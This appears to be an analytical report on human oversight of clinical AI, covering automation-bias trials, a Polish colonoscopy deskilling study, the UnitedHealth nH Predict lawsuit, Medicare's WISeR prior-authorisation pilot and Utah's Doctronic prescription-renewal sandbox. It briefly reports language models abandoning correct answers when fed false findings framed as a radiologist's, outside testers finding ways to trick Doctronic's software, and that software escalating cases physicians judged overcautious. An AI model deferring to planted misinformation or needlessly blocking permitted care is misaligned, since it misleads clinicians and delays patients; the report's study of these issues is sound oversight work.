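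The test conditions were more favorable than real use in one respect, because the researchers knew the right answers and used them to hide every wrong prediction. A real system can rely only on its own estimate of its uncertainty, so it will display some of its confident mistakes.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Another remedy keeps the advice visible and adds a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. The treatment group received a two-part nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding anything. They saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, so that they would not expect perfection.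 For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average verdict of three other language models.

The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. That is about half the loss that Qazi and colleagues measured, but the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be large or almost zero. No group received error-free advice, so the trial can't show how much the errors still lowered the scores of physicians who had the nudge.

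The planted errors may also have made the traffic light seem more effective than it would be in practice. Researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were unlikely to make the same errors. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could be green. A physician who has learned to check less carefully when the light is green would then be more likely to miss the mistake than one without the light.

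Roy and colleagues give a further reason not to treat a second AI as an independent check. They had four models answer questions about 20 medical images and then gave them a false finding. When the finding came from a software tool, the weakest model changed a correct answer in 15 of 18 cases and the strongest in only one of 13. But the strongest changed its answer in 10 of 13 cases when the same finding was presented as a sentence from a radiologist. The pilot was tiny, and the false finding differed in format as well as in its supposed source, so these results are a poor guide to how often such failures would occur in a hospital. Still, they show that software that might be used to correct automation bias can have a similar bias itself.

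### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In all these experiments, the AI advice was on the screen or had just been withheld. A Polish study looked at how doctors perform colonoscopies on days when the AI is off. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

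In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. Because the centres were in a randomised trial, the software was then on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those done in the three months or so after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for 28 years on average.

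| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the fall, this also affects how to read earlier evidence, such as a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials which found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. A trial run in these centres after the software was introduced would have found detection rates of 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. The difference would have looked like a gain, although the same doctors had found adenomas more often before they had the software. Doctors in the comparison groups of other trials may also have been performing below their usual standard.

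### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and they had no comparison centres without AI over the same months. The centres' work also changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and they used the free capacity for patients on their diagnostic waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

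The increase in examinations could have lowered the detection rate even if doctors had lost no skill. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The detection rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients. Doctors with nearly twice as many examinations to do may also have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of the searching.

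The rate with AI is consistent with either explanation. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate should have fallen both with and without AI. It was lower in both cases, though the fall with AI was not statistically significant. But the same would happen if doctors had begun to search less carefully and the software made up for only part of it. Chance may also have played a role. The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) saw the largest fall, as one would expect if that rate had been unusually high.

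It's also unclear how much the missing adenomas mattered. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the introduction of AI as before, and they detected eight cancers after it and six before. Both were too rare for these results to rule out harm, but there was no sign of it.

Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' abilities had not just drifted over time, because such experienced people are unlikely to change much within a few months. By the same argument, the doctors are unlikely to have lost a skill they had practised for decades. A change in attention is more plausible, and the researchers propose that doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while the software was on. Attention might return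 with a reminder or a change of routine, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

### Later evidence and the case for reallocation

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not fall after doctors began using the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary on the study, describes more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of examinations improved, with and without AI, while the others stayed the same.

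Three years is a more convincing period than three months, but this study was also observational, and the team included developers of the software. The commentary suggests that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that difference can't explain the conflicting results, because all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced. The two studies don't settle the question. In a published reply to letters about their paper, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials to show whether the effect is real.

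In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a decline would be bad. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and put their effort into other parts, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to the use of calculators. In their view, it becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities that staff need if the software is absent, degraded or misleading.

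That is a sensible view, but the exception is broad, because a doctor who is supposed to catch misleading outputs needs the ability all the time, not only during a power cut. The software may also help more with some growths than with others. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov say that AI improves the detection of adenomas but has had no significant effect on the detection of serrated lesions, a flatter type of growth that can also lead to cancer. A doctor who waits for the marker to appear may miss the growths that the software is bad at finding. The Polish detection rate excluded most serrated lesions, so the study can't show whether doctors missed more of them.

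### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Experienced doctors learned to search the bowel before the software existed. A clinic can compare their current performance with their earlier results and, if it has slipped, switch the software off until they recover. A trainee who has always worked with a marker on the screen has no earlier results without it, so a before-and-after study like the Polish one could never detect the problem. Researchers would have to compare doctors who trained with AI to doctors who trained without it, and test both groups with the software off.

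Neither colonoscopy study included beginners, so neither shows how AI affects the way trainees learn. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees may not learn to look as systematically as good endoscopists do. They recommend regular sessions without AI, structured tests of competence and specific teaching on serrated lesions. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the matter is important and say there is little evidence. AI could also help trainees learn by pointing out what they have missed. The Thai nurses who used Google's eye-screening software hoped to learn from it in this way. Okumura's results are a little discouraging, because only the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved.

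Never acquiring the skill seems a more serious risk than losing it, though the evidence for it is weaker. Senior doctors who have lost some of their skill still know what careful work without AI looks like. If younger doctors never learn this, then once the senior doctors retire, there may be nobody left who can judge the software's output or teach others to.

### What a human check has to include

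A clinician's signature on an AI output shows that the clinician was present, but for it to count as a check, the clinician should have formed a view before seeing the output, at least where a mistake would be serious. The radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening study worked this way. The clinician's first view should also be recorded, since Rosbach's experts had judged every image two weeks earlier and still moved nearly halfway to the AI's figure. If the first estimate is on the screen beside the second, the clinician can see that they have changed their mind and give a reason. None of these experiments directly compared forming a view before seeing the AI output with forming one afterward, so the benefit is likely but unproven.

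The check must also cover a sample of the cases in which the system flagged nothing, because clinicians who review only alerts will never find the cases it missed. Reviewers need enough time, access to the image or the patient as well as the score, and the ability to do the task unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of practice with the AI switched off.

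The most direct way to test clinicians' review of AI outputs is to count the errors they catch. A hospital could mix cases with known wrong outputs into training sessions and record how many of those outputs its clinicians reject, and how many correct ones they reject by mistake. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment caught fewer than half of the errors, so a hospital that has not run such a test has little reason to assume that its own staff do better.

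All of this takes time, and a full independent reading requires the labour that many hospitals bought the software to save. Some hospitals will reasonably decide that they don't have the time to do this for every patient. They should then treat the output as the decision of an autonomous system, however the product is labelled, and ask for evidence that the software is accurate enough alone, as the FDA did for the eye test.

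## An insurer's algorithm and the reviewer who signs off

American health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a plan will pay for care. These doctors usually work from a file, without meeting the patient. If they accept whatever the software implies, the records will show a physician's decision behind every denial, even though no physician judged the case.

Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth Group let a computer program decide their coverage. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the program, called nH Predict, to estimate how long people would need care after leaving hospital. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth denies the allegation, and no court has yet ruled on it.

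### From prediction to the end of coverage

Many older patients leave hospital too weak to go home and move to a skilled nursing facility for nursing or rehabilitation. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs such care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. As the patient recovers, someone has to keep judging whether the stay still qualifies.

nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in an advocacy newsletter. The company describes the rest of the process in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The program estimates the length of the stay, the intensity of therapy and the help the patient will need afterwards. A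 care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to plan the discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. On those dates the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.

| Person | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Recommend more care and supply records | Make the plan pay |
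| Care coordinator | Approve more days or refer the case | Deny coverage |
| Medical director | Approve or deny | Ignore Medicare's coverage criteria |
| Patient or family | Appeal, pay privately or leave | Keep coverage if the appeal fails |

In principle, this protects patients, since a coordinator alone can extend a stay but only a physician can end coverage. Even by the company's account, though, the prediction can affect when coverage is reviewed. Suppose two patients are recovering equally well, but the program predicts a stay of 17 days for one and 30 for the other. Around day 17, a coordinator may ask whether the first patient still qualifies, but not the second. Each review may be fair, but only the first patient can lose coverage that week. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgement to schedule reviews, so the prediction's effect depends on how freely they depart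 from it.

### Pressure to follow the estimate

HEALTH CARE un-covered credits the news site STAT with first exposing the algorithm in 2023. It reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target for that year of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could give one person an extra week only by shortening other people's stays.

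The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction, regardless of what the patient needed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* quotes UnitedHealth's reply that coverage decisions are "only made by medical directors – not by AI". That doesn't quite answer the report about targets, because medical directors could judge every file conscientiously while coordinators under pressure to end stays on time influence which files they see. Targets also have a legitimate use, since a coordinator who arranges home care early can spare a patient days of needless waiting in a facility.

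naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. Those numbers cannot show whether the physicians' review is real. It would be more useful to know how many minutes a director spends on a case and how often directors refuse to deny one that a coordinator has referred. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, in which the complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors' signatures were a formality.

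### The Senate's figures

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes the subcommittee's view that the data suggested insurers were "substituting judgment about medical necessity with a calculation about financial gain".

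The Senate figures don't show what caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth's staff, procedures and software together in 2019, so the program's effect can't be separated from that of stricter human review. The figures also concern prior authorisation, in which a plan approves care before it starts, whereas the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit lost coverage during a stay. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorisation. It also says coordinators have not used the program for any part of those reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it in the years the Senate figures cover.

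### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that he had the fractures and appealed, and that his plan did not cover his later care. It denies the allegations about how it used the program.

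| Disputed point | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's position | Court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ended coverage | nH Predict, in place of physicians | Physicians, without relying on nH Predict | None yet |
| Pressure on staff | Discipline and dismissal for deviating | Denied | None yet |
| Accuracy | A 90% error rate, known to the company | Denied | None yet |

The families sued in November 2023 and want to represent everyone in the plans who lost benefits through nH Predict. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. The plans' documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding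 what care anyone was due.

The surviving case is therefore about substitution, not misclassification, and the plaintiffs' claim for damages fits this. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the company replaced the promised review with nH Predict. On that theory, a member can have lost something even if the denial was medically correct. This is an unusually clear legal version of the idea that a human decision has value apart from its accuracy, though the plaintiffs measure that value by the price of a premium.

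The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could show whether the review was genuine. They cover how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators and medical directors. The company must also name the reviewers involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. It may withhold the source code and the data, which matter more for testing accuracy than for finding out who made the decisions.

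The case is still far from trial. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify the class and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Both dates may be pushed back. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that in September Elkins moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. She also let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

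### What the 90% figure can support

The best-known allegation against nH Predict, made in *Class Action Complaint* (2023), is that it has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so that share is a very poor guide to the error rate among all denials.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appealed denials that are wrong and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The overall error rate among denials is:

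a × r + (1 − a) × u

If the 0.2% is a share of denials, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody re-examines the other 99,800, so u, the share of those that were wrong, could have any value.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10,160 | 10.2% |
| 50% | 50,080 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 90.0% |
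| All | 99,980 | almost 100% |

The plaintiffs' figures are compatible with an error rate anywhere from near zero to near 100%. The 90% figure is right only if unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones. They probably aren't, because families are more likely to appeal when the patient is clearly unwell and a doctor supports them. But some of the worst errors may never be appealed, since a confused patient with no relatives would struggle to file an appeal.

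A reversal isn't perfect evidence of an error either. The facility may have sent records that the first reviewer lacked, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim wasn't worth contesting. A failed appeal also doesn't prove that the denial was right. Lokken's appeals did not get his later care covered, so his denial counts as correct by the plaintiffs' measure.

Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would describe only the denials, not all of the program's predictions. If a plan reviews 1,000 stays, wrongly denies 90, rightly denies ten and rightly approves the other 900, then 90% of its denials are wrong but 91% of its decisions are right. The screening example in the first section had the same pattern, with flags in place of denials. nH Predict also estimates a number of days, and the reversal rate doesn't measure how far off those estimates are.

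HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers' decisions were therefore reversed roughly 300,000 times, or in nearly one in ten of all denials, not counting errors that nobody appealed. The newsletter also says that federal investigators found reversal rates of about 95% for appealed nursing-facility denials and 97% for those naviHealth had processed. If reversals are nearly as common across the industry, naviHealth's high rate is weak evidence that nH Predict itself is to blame, but good evidence that insurers' first decisions on nursing care are unreliable.

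Independent doctors could settle most of this by reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials. A sample of 400 would let them estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. Medicare could order such a study without waiting for the lawsuit.

### Rules that require an individual decision

Medicare's rules require private plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including their history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, advised plans that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

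California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Under the law, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. It must not replace the provider's decision-making, and state regulators can inspect it. The law probably does little for members of Medicare Advantage plans, because the federal preemption that removed most of the Lokken claims also limits what states can require of those plans.

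Both sets of rules would forbid what the plaintiffs allege, while the process UnitedHealth describes would satisfy the basic requirement that a physician decide each case. A regulator can't tell from a physician's signature which account is accurate. It would need to know how long physicians spend on each file, how often they refuse to deny coverage, and whether staff have targets for keeping close to the algorithm's prediction. A rule against such targets would be easier to enforce than a rule that reviewers must actually consider each case.

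### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state uses AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* explains that a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

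CMS had reason to look at these services. According to an analysis by KFF, a health policy organisation, cited in Financial Express, average spending on each skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024. Medicare might therefore have saved a good deal by paying less for skin substitutes, without reviewing other services such as back injections.

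The most troubling part of the design is how the companies are paid. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports that they receive a percentage of the savings from denied claims, though CMS says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. How well the penalties work depends on how many patients appeal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $200 for each denial that stands and pays $1,000 for each one reversed. A patient has an 80% chance of needing the treatment, and one in ten wrongly denied patients appeals and wins. The chance of a reversal is 8%, so a denial earns the company $184 on average and costs it $80 in penalties. The company would profit from refusing care that the patient probably needs, but it would lose money if half of wrongly denied patients appealed and won.

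Cohere Health, which runs the reviews in Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. This is a sensible division of labour, but the clinician still knows that the software didn't approve the request. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians seemed to read a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. A reviewer may likewise take the lack of an automatic approval as a sign that the request is weak, which would be automation bias without any explicit advice from the software. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports an estimate by federal and company officials that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt.

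The first results show that the pilot reduces treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and the pilot's other services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the fall.

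Neprash said it isn't yet clear from the study whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The counts also don't distinguish treatment that a reviewer refused from treatment that came late or that a doctor never requested because of the paperwork. Every patient in the pilot faced both prior authorisation and AI, so isolating the AI's effect would require a comparison with ordinary human review.

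The delays are better documented than the denials. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, spent ten hours on the road to get one injection for his back, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks instead of the intended 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained records showing that within three months the agency had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct problems. Abe Sutton, whose office at CMS runs the pilot, says the program aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

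Doctors can skip prior authorisation, but the same company reviews the claim after treatment and may refuse payment. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), doctors at the University of Washington describe denials that overrode their clinical judgement and appeals that took weeks.

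## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Since around the start of 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask software from Doctronic, a New York start-up, to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. A physician still approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The state plans to move that review to after the patient has the medicine, and later to have only a sample of renewals reviewed.

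Renewing a prescription means classifying the patient as fit to continue the medicine, even though it looks like clerical work. A false negative is a renewal that the software should have stopped, for example because the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. A false positive sends a patient to a doctor when they only needed more of the same medicine.

### What the state agreed not to enforce

Ordinarily, only licensed professionals may renew a prescription in Utah. Doctronic could start renewing prescriptions by AI because the state runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the government temporarily suspends chosen rules for a company and studies the results. The legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can't waive a rule without the agreement of the agency that regulates the field.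 Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A U.S. Senate bill from September 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

The argument for a sandbox is that nobody can learn how well AI renews prescriptions while the law forbids it. That's a fair argument for an experiment, but Utah's has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way. It can reveal some errors, but researchers will struggle to use it to show that patients are better off.

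The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", all parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the clinician relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. Utah has therefore agreed to tolerate a clinician's signature without the clinician's judgement, the same practice that the families suing UnitedHealth complain of.

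Under the waiver, other state and federal laws still apply, harmed patients keep their legal remedies, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### From the request to the pharmacy

The patient opens an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and the medicine, then queries Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician.

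Otherwise the chatbot asks why the patient takes the medicine and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests the treatment requires. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a price of $4 per renewal.

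The software is not allowed to start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the company left out injectables. The original list of 192 medicines included many mild ones, such as vitamin D and antihistamines, but also antidepressants, the steroid prednisone, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.

### Moving the physician from before to after

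The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In Phase One the software gives advice. From Phase Two it is an autonomous system, because the patient can collect the medicine before any clinician has looked at the case.

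News reports describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review reported 250 reviews for each class of medicine, which would be much stricter than 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company checks only 10% of cases in Phase Two, which would be looser. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so either report might reflect a change, but patients should be able to find out which rules apply.

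As far as the public record shows, the pilot was still in Phase One in December 2026. The latest account to give a phase is Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an October article from a Hungarian news site. It reports that a doctor must approve every renewal the software recommends. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month. The agreement can be extended once, for up to a year, but public reports don't make clear whether the state has extended it.

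### The first five months

In May the state released results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the physicians judged 31% of these escalations overcautious. Per 1,000 requests:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
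| Software escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |

ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* explains that the physicians in the 65 cases wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They usually hadn't found a dangerous mistake.

The physicians would have approved 91% of the renewals the software recommended, but that figure doesn't measure how many doubtful requests the software caught. The physicians would have held back 258 of the 1,000 requests. The software escalated 193 of these, a sensitivity of 75%, and recommended renewing the other 65. It also recommended renewing 655 of the 742 requests the physicians would have renewed, a specificity of 88%.

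These figures are calculated as if the first physician were always right. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and thought that most needed no further information. If approval by either physician counts, agreement rises to 97%, leaving about 22 disputed renewals per 1,000 requests, and sensitivity rises to about 90%. But the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so this check could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

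There are larger reasons for caution. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each case using the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the software and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. If the physicians also saw the software's recommendation before forming a view, automation bias would increase agreement further. Agreement also does not measure patient outcomes. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it becomes aware of, but a patient who faints at home may never connect the fall with a tablet, and so may never tell the company.

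About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

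An independent review would help with several of these problems. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had started one. In October, Origo was still describing results based on reports from physicians in the programme, so the review had apparently not yet changed what the public knew.

The company may also change the software, in which case the five-month figures would describe a version no longer in use. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because the physicians thought many of the escalations were overcautious. Moving the threshold in this way would spare some of the 87 patients an unneeded review, but would probably also let through some of the 193 whom the software had rightly stopped.

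The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it advances, including how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark. A later Utah agreement with another company, Nolla Health, requires at least 95% agreement. Doctronic's rate is either 91%, which would fail that standard, or 97%, which would pass, depending on how disagreements are counted. Whoever chooses the counting method can therefore decide whether the physician's prior review ends, which is a good reason to choose the method before seeing the results.

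### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can easily fail to turn up in 250 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the results leave reasonably plausible is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

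(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 cases it gives 3/250, or 1.2%.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate (95%) | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

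The 1.2% is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. But finding no errors in Phase One would not rule out a rate that high, and at that rate about 12 of the 1,000 patients in Phase Two could collect an unsafe renewal before a physician saw the case.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 clean reviews count as only about 125, and the bound doubles to 2.4%. The rule also assumes that the 250 cases resemble future ones, but 250 patients spread over 192 medicines is little more than one per medicine. If only five of them took flecainide and all five renewals were sound, the exact formula would still allow an error rate of 45% for that drug. The 250 reviews per class that Becker's Hospital Review described would have partly fixed this, and Phase One would have needed 2,250 reviews because the agreement sorts its medicines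 into nine classes.

Nobody audits 30,000 renewals before letting a new doctor work alone, but a new doctor has spent years making decisions under supervision, and a flaw in Doctronic's software could affect everyone who uses it. No number of error-free cases could establish Oskowitz's claim that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

The evidence from before the launch was even more limited. Doctronic had compared its software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters and reported that treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care also mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a renewal requires deciding whether a patient should stay on the same medicine for another three months.

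### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and recommended immediate suspension. It argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

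The American College of Physicians (ACP) also objected to any renewal that a physician doesn't review at the time. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the medicine is causing it.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their suggestions. The state also said that the letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, should have come out of a public meeting.

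The state was right that Phase One, in which a physician is still involved, carries little extra risk. But the board objected chiefly to removing the physician, which would happen only after Phase One. The state promised in its reply that Phase Two would begin only after "consistent safety", but it did not define the phrase.

The board's complaint about consultation was stronger than its case for suspending the pilot. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

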